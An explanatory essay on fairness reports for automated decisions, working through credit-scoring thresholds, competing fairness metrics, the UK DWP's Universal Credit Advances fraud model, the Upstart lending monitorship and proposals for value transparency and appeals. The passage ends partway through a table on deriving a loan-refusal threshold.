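# Value Transparency and Appeals in Automated Decisions: What They Add to Fairness Reports

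## How automated decisions are made and how their fairness is reported

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely determines, from data. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, and welfare agencies use them to choose which benefit claims to check for fraud. These decisions can go against some groups more often than others, so some organisations produce fairness reports, which compare a system's decisions or errors between groups using one or more statistical measures. Two other practices address matters that these comparisons don't settle. Value transparency means making the goals, norms and trade-offs built into a system accessible, along with the reasons for them. In an appeal, the affected person asks someone with the power to change the decision to reconsider it.

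### From application to refusal

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of €10,000. She is the decision subject, the person the system decides about. Before she applied, a developer (a team inside the bank or an outside supplier) built a scoring model from the records of earlier borrowers whose repayment history the bank knew. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, list typical inputs: income, assets, the ratio of debt to income, occupation, banking and payment data, and contract terms such as loan size. They assume that the bank leaves out sensitive attributes such as gender, in line with banking regulation. Leaving gender out may not be enough, because a combination of income, sector and employment history can reveal it. When they tested models for fairness on a database of retail borrowers, most passed once gender was removed, but some highly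 non-linear ones still failed.

The model uses the woman's data to calculate a risk score, an estimate of how likely an unwanted outcome is. Here that outcome is default, and her score is 0.23. If the model is well calibrated, about 23 of every 100 applicants with that score would default. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, warns against reading such a score as the probability for one individual. The score describes the group of people who share it and doesn't show which of them would default.

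The bank refuses applicants whose risk score is above a set threshold. If a repaid loan of this size earns the bank €1,000 and a default costs it €4,000, then at risk *p* the expected gain from lending is (1 − *p*) × €1,000 and the expected loss is *p* × €4,000. The two are equal at *p* = 0.20. A bank that considers only its own money sets the threshold there and refuses the applicant, even though it estimates that 77 in 100 people with her score would repay.

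That threshold is a value choice, meaning a design decision that could reasonably have been different and that affects whose interests are served. The calculation leaves out the harm a refusal does to the applicant, and a bank that included it would set the threshold higher. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that any threshold accepts some wrong decisions in advance, and that how many to accept is an ethical question for the decision maker.

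The bank in this example is the deploying organisation, which runs the system and acts on its output. If the woman appeals, her case goes to a reviewer, the person or body that decides appeals. These roles can also be split among more organisations. Lenders in Germany buy scores from SCHUFA, a private credit agency, which raises the question of who made the decision when a low score leads to a refusal. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the agency's score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on the German judges' account of lending practice, in which an insufficient score led to refusal in almost every case.

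In other systems the score only guides an official. The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays advances to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, a state benefit. It made 1.4 million of these payments in 2024–25. Its Advances model, which Counsel magazine describes as trained on past fraudulent claims, gives each request a risk score and flags those above a threshold. According to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a member of staff then reviews the evidence and approves or declines the request. That employee sees no risk rating and does not know whether the case was flagged by the model or comes from a control group mixed in with the flagged cases. DWP concludes that the model does no automated decision making, which is a fair description of refusals. But the same document mentions requests "approved automatically", so for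 many people below the threshold the score seems to help decide the request without an official.

### The measures that fairness reports use

The table below sorts 200 invented loan applicants, 100 from each of two groups, by what the bank decided and what would have happened if all of them had received loans.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, refused | 15 | 30 |
| Would default, accepted (false negatives) | 5 | 10 |
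| Would repay, refused (false positives) | 5 | 10 |
| Would repay, accepted | 75 | 50 |
| **Base rate of default** | 20% | 40% |
| **Acceptance rate** | 80% | 60% |
| **False positive rate** | 5 of 80 (6%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| **False negative rate** | 5 of 20 (25%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| **Reliability of a refusal** | 15 of 20 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

A false positive is a person the system refuses or flags even though the unwanted outcome did not occur or would not have occurred. A false negative is a person the system accepts or does not flag even though the unwanted outcome occurs. The base rate is the share of a group in which the unwanted outcome occurs. "Positive" here refers to the unwanted outcome, as in a medical test, but usage varies. Hurlin and colleagues count repayment as the positive outcome, so their false positive is a borrower who gets a loan and does not repay it. *Classification*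 calls this reversal a frequent source of confusion, and anyone comparing error rates from two fairness reports should check which outcome each report counts as positive.

Equal acceptance rates require the bank to accept the same share of each group:

P(accepted | group A) = P(accepted | group B).

The measure is called statistical parity, demographic parity, group fairness or, in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026), "benchmarking". The invented bank fails it because it accepts 80% of group A and 60% of group B. It also fails the four-fifths rule, a rough tolerance that US employment regulators adopted in 1978, since 60 divided by 80 is 0.75. However, a bank that made no errors would accept the same shares, because 80 people in group A and 60 in group B would repay. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows more generally that when base rates differ,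 a perfect predictor cannot have equal acceptance rates. One response is to compare only similar applicants, such as those with the same income and credit history, which Hurlin and colleagues call conditional statistical parity. Someone then has to choose which characteristics make applicants similar.

Equal error rates, also called equalized odds or separation, require both kinds of error to be equally common among the people who could suffer them:

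P(refused | would repay, A) = P(refused | would repay, B), and

P(accepted | would default, A) = P(accepted | would default, B).

The bank meets the second condition, with a rate of 25% in each group, but fails the first. Applicants from group B who would repay are nearly three times as likely to be refused as those from group A who would repay. Some reports require only one of the two conditions. In lending, the first matters most to applicants, and Hurlin and colleagues call it equal opportunity because it gives everyone who would repay the same chance of a loan. According to *Classification*, the argument for using error rates is that they show who is harmed by the system's mistakes.

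Equal reliability of a refusal or flag, usually called predictive parity, looks at the people on the wrong side of the threshold and asks how many belong there:

P(would default | refused, A) = P(would default | refused, B).

The bank passes this test because 75% of the people it refused in each group would have defaulted. A related condition on the score itself, called sufficiency, requires that applicants with the same score default equally often, whichever group they come from. Ordinary model training tends to produce sufficiency, so Hurlin and colleagues do not regard it as a strict test of fairness.

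So this bank could truthfully report that its refusals are equally reliable in both groups, even though it wrongly refuses creditworthy people in group B almost three times as often as those in the other group. Choosing another measure would change the verdict, and when base rates differ between groups, the bank generally cannot satisfy all the fairness measures at once.

A real bank could not fill in the whole table, because it observes default only among the people it lent to. For a fraud system, the missing data concern the requests it did not flag, because officials investigate the flagged ones and can miss fraud among the rest.

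### What a fairness report contains and who reads it

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed an influential template, the model card, which is a document of one or two pages for any trained model. A card names the developer and the intended use, lists the groups that matter for that use, gives the performance measures and decision thresholds, and describes the test data. It then breaks the results down by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and gender, and ends with ethical considerations and caveats.

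One practical example is DWP's assessment, which covers requests scored between April 2024 and March 2025. It compares groups by the share of their requests that the model flagged and the share of those flags that proved correct. It gives no false positive or false negative rates, perhaps because nobody checks most of the unflagged requests. A flag counts as correct when the official declines to pay, so the measure of reliability depends on officials' judgement. DWP could not compare flagged claimants by ethnicity or disability because too few had answered its equality questions. Age is the only legally protected characteristic in the analysis, but DWP also compared claimants by nationality, reported illness and whether the claim came from a couple.

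For each characteristic, DWP divides a group's rate by that of the largest group and calls the difference notable if the ratio falls outside 0.80 to 1.25. The ratio depends on which rate is used. In the invented table, group B's acceptance rate is 0.75 times group A's, just outside that range, but its refusal rate is twice group A's. DWP uses flag rates, which are the more sensitive option when a system flags few people.

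The model flagged requests from non-UK nationals more often than those from UK nationals, but officials declined flagged requests from both groups at an equivalent rate. Non-UK nationals were thus in the position of group B, with more flags of equal reliability. A lender that relied on predictive parity would record this as a pass. DWP expects groups that are flagged more often to also have more of their flagged requests declined, so it treated the result as an inconsistency. The result was worse for some age groups, which were flagged more often and less accurately. DWP decided to retrain the model, kept it running in the meantime, and found "minimal concerns" of discrimination overall.

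In banking, the main readers of such analyses are the lender's own validation teams and the financial supervisor. Public bodies' analyses reach a wider audience, sometimes without the body choosing to publish them. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that DWP's earlier fairness analysis was an 11-page internal document until the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it under freedom of information rules. After criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the department promised to publish its analyses of bias, according to the Public Law Project. Regulators also read them. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors EU citizens' rights in Britain, looked into possible nationality discrimination in the handling of advances and closed the matter without further action, according to IMA's *DWP's fraud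 investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that affected individuals would also use model cards to understand a system and pursue remedies. The woman with the score of 0.23 could learn from a model card how often the bank wrongly refuses people like her, but not whether it had wrongly refused her. She might also not learn why the threshold is 0.20.

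### Two complements: value transparency and appeals

Value transparency concerns the whole system and is meant for the public. The invented bank would publish how late a payment must be to count as a default, what it weighed when it set the threshold, and why it tests the reliability of refusals instead of error rates. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, explains why automation makes these matters pressing. Traditional bureaucracies seldom state their values separately from their policies, and officials work out the balance as they go, but a predictive model needs an explicit goal before anyone can build it. If the organisation does not set that goal deliberately, the developers may choose whatever is technically convenient, and in the public sector they have no authority to do so.

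An appeal challenges one decision about one person. Suppose the bank's file on the woman includes somebody else's debt. She could have pointed this out to a loan officer. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the same textbook, observes that an automated process may give her no equivalent opportunity. Narayanan places appeals among the protections that apply to individual decisions once a system is in use, whereas bias audits mainly concern its design. He adds that organisations tend to resist appeals because appeals need human staff, and saving on staff was a large part of why they automated. However, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) note that the US constitution often requires public agencies to provide an effective way to challenge a decision as part of due process. Contestation is a wider term for any challenge to an automated decision or to the system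 behind it. A lawsuit against the bank's whole scoring model would be contestation but not an appeal.

Organisations also offer refused applicants explanations and recourse, but neither is an appeal. An explanation tells the woman why the system refused her, for example that her ratio of debt to income pushed her score above the threshold. Recourse is advice on what she could change in her circumstances to get a different decision, such as paying off €3,000 before reapplying. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse, which assumes that the refusal was correct, from contestation, which starts from the possibility that it was wrong. Recourse would be poor advice here because it would have her pay off a debt she does not owe. The explanation is more useful because it directs her to the debt figure, though Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanation methods by themselves give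 weak grounds for overturning a decision. To get the loan, she still needs a reviewer who will look at her evidence and can reverse the refusal.

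## What a fairness report does not show

### Why the measures conflict

The invented bank's refusals were equally reliable in both groups, but its false positive rates were far apart. A slightly better model would not have removed this difference, because an identity links the error rates of any such system to the base rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is the base rate of default. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused people who would have defaulted.

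The identity comes from counting applicants. Of N applicants, pN would default, and the bank refuses a share (1 − FNR) of these, so it makes pN(1 − FNR) correct refusals. For every correct refusal there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of mistaken refusals, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N applicants who would repay gives the false positive rate.

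Suppose a bank assesses two groups of 1,000 applicants, and 40% of the first group and 20% of the second would default. In both groups, 80% of the bank's refusals are correct, and it accepts 30% of the people who would default.

| | Base rate 40% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 400 | 200 |
| Would default, refused | 280 | 140 |
| Would repay | 600 | 800 |
| Would repay, refused | 70 | 35 |
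| **False positive rate** | 11.7% | 4.4% |

Because the two groups default at different rates, making refusals equally reliable in both leaves their error rates unequal. The bank can only choose which measures differ between the groups. If it could cut the first group's false positive rate to 4.4% and still catch 280 defaulters, its refusals would be 91% reliable in that group and 80% reliable in the second. If it instead reached 4.4% by refusing fewer people in the first group, with reliability still at 80%, it would miss 74% of that group's defaulters instead of 30%. The conflict disappears only when both groups default at the same rate or the bank never refuses anyone who would repay.

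The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out this identity in 2017. That year, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores. Unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a score that is calibrated in both groups cannot also have the same average for defaulters in each group and the same average for repayers in each group. Both papers grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Narayanan notes that COMPAS satisfies other criteria, such as calibration.

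Someone still has to decide which fairness measure ought to hold, because the figures do not settle it. A creditworthy applicant has reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the chance that the bank wrongly refuses someone like her. The bank can reply that equalising the rate would usually require a separate threshold for each group, so two applicants with the same risk score could get different answers. Narayanan doubts that scholars can resolve such disputes. In 2016, Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency, and the service reached more than twice as large a share of white residents as of Black residents. How much of that gap Amazon should have closed depends on how far a company must make up for past injustice. Narayanan argues that people could devise a fairness definition to support almost any answer, and he would leave the question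 to democratic politics.

### Unfairness that equal statistics miss

Even if the base rates and every fairness measure are equal across groups, an applicant could have a sound objection to being refused.

A bank may reject a woman for a loan because her file contains somebody else's debt. This adds at most one false positive to her group's total, and the bank may not count it because it never finds out that she would have repaid. If such mix-ups are equally common in both groups, both false positive rates rise and the gap between them stays the same.

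Her file may also be accurate but incomplete, for example if she starts a better-paid job next month and the form has no field for it. Narayanan cites research finding that American judges often override risk scores because of moral considerations the designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. But knowing more does not guarantee a better decision. In one study he cites, only 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently by using information it lacked.

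Sometimes a person's result depends on an arbitrary choice between models. In the invented table from the previous section, the bank wrongly refuses 5 of the 80 people in group A who would repay. A second model could produce the same table, and therefore the same fairness report, while wrongly refusing five different people. The bank's choice of model would then decide whether each of those ten people gets a loan. Researchers can measure how often equally good models disagree, but comparisons between groups do not show this.

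A fairness report does not show whether the rule itself is lawful or justified. A welfare agency that misread the law and cut everyone's benefit by a tenth would treat all groups alike. A bank that picked applicants by lottery would have equal acceptance rates and equal error rates across groups, even if their base rates differed. Bias audits are now standard practice for hiring software, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. German journalists tested one tool that rates applicants on video and found that it gave the same video much higher scores after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

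Even an accurate tool can serve a questionable purpose. Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, since detaining people for crimes they have not committed is controversial. He describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify the people who pose that risk. Their conclusion is about where to set the threshold for detention, and it would apply equally if the tool treated every group identically.

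A fair score can also lead to unfair decisions when an organisation combines it with other steps. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento showed in 2018 that components which are fair on their own can form an unfair system, and that unfair components can form a system that meets a fairness standard. Suppose a bank runs a credit check and a fraud check, and refuses anyone whom either check flags. Each check flags 20% of group A and 20% of group B, so each would pass a test of equal acceptance on its own. If the two checks always flag the same people in group A, the bank refuses 20% of that group. If they flag people in group B independently of each other, it refuses 36%.

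A fairness report can also miss how officials act on a score. When Kentucky introduced risk assessment for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black ones. According to the research Narayanan quotes, the scores were no more biased than the judges had been. Within any one county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. An audit of the scores alone would not have shown this difference between judges.

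### Upstart and the price of a smaller disparity

Upstart is an American lending platform whose machine learning model uses non-traditional data, including where applicants studied. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that otherwise similar applicants paid more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the group and a civil rights organisation to let an outside law firm, Relman Colfax, test its model. The agreement was to run for two years from the first report (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

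Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of them, describes two kinds of test. One looked for proxies, variables that help predict default solely or largely because they correlate with a protected characteristic such as race. The firm found no good evidence of any. It warned that its method tested only individual inputs, and that a machine learning model can combine several harmless inputs into a proxy.

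The second test compared outcomes, mainly using the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by a comparison group's. Relman Colfax treated a statistically significant difference as large enough to matter if the ratio was below 0.90, a stricter limit than the four-fifths rule. The ratio for Black applicants was below that limit. In the firm's experience this is not unusual for a credit model, and it does not by itself prove that the law was broken.

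Thresholds like this one affect how people describe the results. Relman Colfax found that Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced some differences in borrowing costs, but none large enough to cross its threshold. The parties' announcement, Protect Borrowers' *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), says that the firm "did not find pricing disparities".

Under US lending law, a model that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the lender's legitimate needs. Relman Colfax therefore searched for alternatives to Upstart's model by changing its settings and combination of variables. The firm ruled out any alternative that created a new disparity for another group or significantly worsened an existing one. It found one that would probably have been viable and would have reduced the disparity for Black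 applicants. Upstart updated its model before the firm finished, so the firm recommended its search method instead of that alternative.

Upstart accepted most of Relman Colfax's recommendations, but the two could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative model may lose. Suppose the existing model scores 80 on a measure of accuracy, give or take 2 points, and the alternative scores 79. Relman Colfax would count the alternative as good enough because 79 lies within the existing model's likely range of 78 to 82. Upstart compares the two models directly. Both score the same applicants, so chance affects them in much the same way. The difference might therefore be 1 point, give or take 0.3, which would make the alternative measurably worse.

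Upstart argued that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible, because the lenders and investors who supply its capital are highly sensitive to accuracy. Relman Colfax replied that a measurable difference in accuracy can be too small to matter in practice. Some lenders keep using a model whose performance drops by up to 5% on newer data, so it would be hard for them to call the same drop unacceptable when it would reduce a disparity. The firm also found that an alternative model could predict default practically as well as Upstart's, but a difference appeared when the models also had to predict early repayment.

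Upstart seems to have the better statistical method for testing whether two models differ. But that method cannot determine how much accuracy is worth giving up to approve more Black applicants. That is a value choice, and no court has yet made clear what limit the law places on it. Relman Colfax conceded that a court might require an alternative model to be as accurate as the existing one, but warned that lenders would then rarely adopt an alternative, because developers have already tuned the existing model to do well on the measure used in the comparison.

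Upstart has also questioned how much of the disparity a lender can be expected to remove. In a statement to National Mortgage News, it called lower approval rates for Black applicants an industry-wide problem "driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores". Upstart may well be right about the cause, but a lender is still responsible for choosing the less discriminatory of two workable models.

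### The Department for Work and Pensions' benefit models

DWP had no outside monitor, so it chose its own test for the Advances model and judged the result itself. The table gives the main ratios from the 2025 assessment, where 1.00 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Relative flag rate | Relative reliability of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
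| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model flagged people aged 66 and over at 49 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but the older group made up only 0.1% of the data, and DWP advises caution about the comparison.

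DWP calls a result good if the two ratios move in the same direction, as they do for the youngest group, couples and people who report an illness. This test is lenient. A flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a flag on a single claimant, a worse result than the one DWP found unsatisfactory for people aged 55 to 65. Couples still pass the test because the model also flagged them slightly less often. If more than about a fifth of the flags on single claimants were correct, couples received more mistaken flags per request than single claimants did.

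The nationality figures show that equally reliable flags can still burden one group more when flag rates differ. If 40% of flags are correct in both groups, the other 60% are mistaken, and non-UK nationals receive 2.27 times as many mistaken flags per request as UK nationals. The finding of equal reliability is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on officials' own decisions. If officials declined non-UK nationals more readily, flags on that group would look more accurate than they were, even if the risk rating were hidden from officials.

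Officials see a control group alongside the flagged requests. It includes a random sample of low-risk requests, which DWP uses partly to monitor false negatives. DWP therefore has some of the data it would need to estimate error rates for each group, although the sample may be too small to give useful answers. A mistaken flag did modest harm to most people with a legitimate request. The typical delay was one day, though these people had asked for money to live on before their first benefit payment.

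DWP's earlier internal analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, as Computer Weekly reported, and the department saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained analyses of the Advances model and several pilot tools, and its *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* describes the Advances model as "riddled with algorithmic bias". The department and its critics mostly agree that disparities exist but disagree about whether the pattern of fraud justifies them. DWP's two ratios are weak evidence on that question.

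They also disagree about whether the model is worth having. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. He credited the department's wider controls with preventing much more fraud. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that when journalists asked whether the savings exceeded the money spent on the model, DWP did not tell them. A spokesperson replied that the model was three times better at identifying fraud risk, a figure that compares it with random selection and leaves out its cost.

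In 2025 the Advances model was the only machine learning model that DWP was using at scale. By November 2026 the department was testing another to select Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). DWP said that staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants. These reviews, called Targeted Case Reviews, check whether people are receiving the correct amount. They can uncover underpayment as well as overpayment or fraud, according to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*.

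A month earlier, the MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of the rates and said that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The Advances model does refer requests to staff, who check them for fraud, so the department apparently does not regard that check as an investigation. It used this narrow definition to avoid a question about group differences that applies just as much to such checks.

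### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

Narayanan draws a more radical conclusion from problems like these, which is that treating a statistical property of a model as if it were justice is "effectively a category error". He argues that people who ask whether an algorithm is fair could mean one of two things. They may be asking about its statistical properties, which have only a tenuous connection with what happens to people. Or they may be asking about the whole decision process, including the officials, the organisation and the available remedies, and studying the algorithm cannot answer that question.

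Narayanan also argues that companies found demands for statistical fairness less threatening than demands for reform, and that a successful bias audit can draw attention away from whether a product works. In hiring or welfare, the algorithm may itself distract from a failing institution, and correcting the algorithm's statistics would then be "a bandage for a bandage". But he admits that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms.

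Narayanan argues convincingly that equal statistics do not prove a system is fair. His case is less convincing as a reason to stop comparing groups, and he accepts that fairness measures can serve as diagnostics. Amazon abandoned a tool for screening CVs after finding a gender bias, and a British police force changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan's own evidence from Kentucky compares Black and white defendants. It was informative because the researchers measured who was released as well as how the tool had scored them. Organisations could likewise compare groups at each stage, from the score to the official's decision and the result of any appeal.

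Such comparisons can also reveal patterns that no single appellant can see. A refused Upstart applicant knows her own result but not other groups' approval rates. A 60-year-old whose Universal Credit advance arrives a day late cannot know that the model flags people her age 2.8 times as often as people around 40, or that those flags are much less likely to be right. She also has no refusal to appeal, because she received the money.

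## What value transparency requires

Even if the invented bank published every error rate in its table, applicants would not know why it refuses people at a risk of 0.20 rather than 0.25. To judge that choice, they would need to know what the bank was trying to achieve and whose losses it counted. Philosophers have worked out in some detail what an organisation would have to publish for outsiders to judge such a choice.

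### Design publicity

A counterfactual explanation tells a refused applicant what would have changed the result, for example that she would have got the loan with €300 more in monthly income. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, object that she must take it for granted that lenders may judge people by income. Such explanations can also mislead. If a lender discriminates through postcodes, race will not appear among the factors. If the lender uses race to bring two groups' error rates closer together, the explanation may show that an applicant of another race would have got the loan, which looks like discrimination even though the lender was trying to prevent it.

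Loi and colleagues want organisations to explain what a system is for. People who know that a chair is meant to be stable and comfortable can understand why it has four legs and a shaped seat without knowing any physics. Their account, called design publicity, has four parts. They illustrate it with a stadium whose owners are considering face recognition at the gates to keep out terrorists.

The first part is the goal and the reasons for it, including who benefits. The stadium's main goal is to prevent an attack, but the owners probably also want the system to be reliable and fair, and to cause little disruption. Loi and colleagues use the term value transparency for this part alone, although many trade-offs between values only appear in the second part.

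The second part, translation, explains how the organisation turned the goal into something a computer can measure. An airline that wants to predict which customers it will lose could count someone as lost after a year without revenue, or only after a year with neither revenue nor flights. A passenger who flew only on free promotional tickets would be lost under the first definition but not the second. The stadium's vendor would disclose that it treats letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away a harmless fan, and so trains the system to be right as often as possible. It would also disclose that it defines fairness as equal error rates across race and gender groups.

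Performance, the third part, covers how well the system does on these measures and how the organisation tested it. The vendor would publish the error rates for each group and describe the photographs it used, including whether any ethnic group appeared in only a few of them. It would also say whether it tested the system under the same conditions as at the gates, since face recognition can work worse in poor light.

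The fourth part is proof of consistency, meaning that the operator applied the same rule to everyone. This depends on how people use the system, not on the model itself. It is necessary but far from sufficient, because an operator could apply a discriminatory rule consistently. Loi and colleagues cite work by Joshua Kroll and others on technical methods that can prove a system followed a fixed rule even if nobody can interpret the rule. After retraining, two identical applicants may get different answers a month apart, so the organisation should announce and justify changes to the model.

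Loi and colleagues conclude from these four parts that if a lender's goals are worth pursuing, its system achieves them well enough, and it applies the system consistently, then each of its decisions is justified, even the refusal of a person who would have repaid. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people's shares are just if they result from just institutions that are run consistently. Whether consistency also rules out exceptions for unusual cases is a separate dispute.

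Publishing the four parts does not make an organisation's goals acceptable, and Loi and colleagues do not suggest that it does. The organisation only has to commit itself to claims that others can challenge, even if it does not persuade everyone. For example, security experts could object that admitting a terrorist is far worse than delaying a fan, and campaigners could point to racial bias in how the police compiled the database of suspects.

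### Including the people around the system

Design publicity describes the algorithm in detail but includes little about the officials who use it or what happens when they make a mistake. An alternative called value-based transparency is meant to fill this gap. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) credits this approach to Buijsman and applies it to the training of generative AI.

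The main objection to design publicity is that people are affected by the whole decision process, not just the algorithm. In a pilot of software meant to detect cardiac arrests during emergency calls, the call handlers ignored its output, so its accuracy made no difference to callers. Design publicity does not require an organisation to report on human oversight or how effectively people can contest a decision. It also leaves out whether the process gives people a hearing and takes their needs into account, both of which affect whether they see a decision as legitimate.

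In defence of Loi and colleagues, nothing in their account prevents an organisation from listing oversight and contestability among its goals. But their examples concentrate on accuracy and on error rates for groups, and an organisation that followed them closely could easily omit the rest. Value-based transparency makes the omission harder because it starts from the whole process. It asks the organisation to publish five items:

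1. the values that matter for the decision process as a whole
2. what each value means in this setting
3. a measurable requirement for each value
4. the results on those measures, and whether they hold up over time
5. the conflicts between values, and what the organisation chose

For a fraud detection system, fairness might mean that false accusations fall equally on different groups. The agency would then compare false positive rates across groups, both for the algorithm's flags and for the officials' final decisions. Contestability might mean that people can get a mistaken accusation corrected with little harm. The agency could measure that by how many mistakes it corrected and how much harm the accused suffered in the meantime.

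The fourth item prevents the organisation from reporting good intentions instead of results. For instance, the statement that developers took care to avoid overfitting could be true of a system that is right 60% of the time or 99% of the time.

Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, add that whether information is adequate depends on its audience and purpose. A civil society group checking a credit scoring system for fairness needs information on its design, its training data, the lender's procedures and the overall results. A refused applicant who wants to contest her result needs the reasons for it, in terms she can understand. Hayes and colleagues also point out that information can be available but hard to find, for example in a footnote that no web search turns up. The five items mainly serve the civil society group. They give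 an applicant the rule and the reasoning behind it, but not the details of her case.

### Where the value choices are

The most important choice may be what the system predicts. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used tool, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

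The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much their care would cost. Sicker patients generally cost more because they need more care, but unequal access means that the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. In the study's sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average but cost only 12% more. As a result, Black patients at the threshold for automatic selection had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients at the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

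A fairness report could easily have missed this. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, so anyone who compared predicted and actual costs would have found it fair. But if the developer had published "identify the sickest patients" as the goal and "next year's spending" as the measure, a reader could have asked whether the two match for patients who struggle to see a doctor.

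Health systems could also have chosen a different goal. They assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme. A hospital that wanted to help the patients who would benefit most, sickest or not, would need another measure. If it mainly wanted to save money, predicted spending might have been a reasonable one.

Values also affect which data a developer uses. Diagnoses measure illness more directly than spending does, but a model that uses them could make more errors overall if the hospital has fewer complete records of them. An employer looking for good staff could train a model on managers' ratings of CVs, but the model may reproduce the managers' prejudices. The employer could instead use sales figures, which are easier to measure but leave out teamwork. In each case the developer has to decide which kind of mistake is more tolerable.

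A fairness measure can harm the people it is meant to help. In 2018, Lydia Liu and colleagues simulated lending to two groups and found that equal acceptance rates could widen the financial gap between them. To equalise the rates, the lender may have to make more loans to people in the poorer group who cannot repay them, and defaulting leaves those borrowers worse off. A lender that chooses this measure should therefore explain why it expects the benefits of wider access to credit to outweigh the harm from additional defaults.

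### Deriving the threshold

The threshold is the easiest value choice to express in numbers. Let *p* be an applicant's risk of default. The lender loses *L* if she defaults and earns *G* if she repays. Refusing her when she would have repaid harms her by *H*, measured in the same currency.

If the lender accepts her, the expected result is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. If it refuses her, it earns nothing, but there is a probability of 1 − *p* that she would have repaid and suffers the harm *H*. The expected result of refusing is therefore −(1 − *p*)*H*. A lender that takes both parties' losses into account should refuse when accepting gives the worse result:

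(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* < −(1 − *p*)*H*

Moving the harm to the left-hand side gives (1 − *p*)(*G* + *H*) < *pL*, and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > (*G* + *H*) / (*G* + *H* + *L*)

Suppose a default costs the lender €5,000 and a repaid loan earns it €500. The table shows how the threshold depends on the harm the lender attributes to a wrongful refusal, and what happens to an applicant with a 15% risk of default.

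| Harm of a wrongful refusal (*H*) | Threshold | Applicant with a 15% risk |
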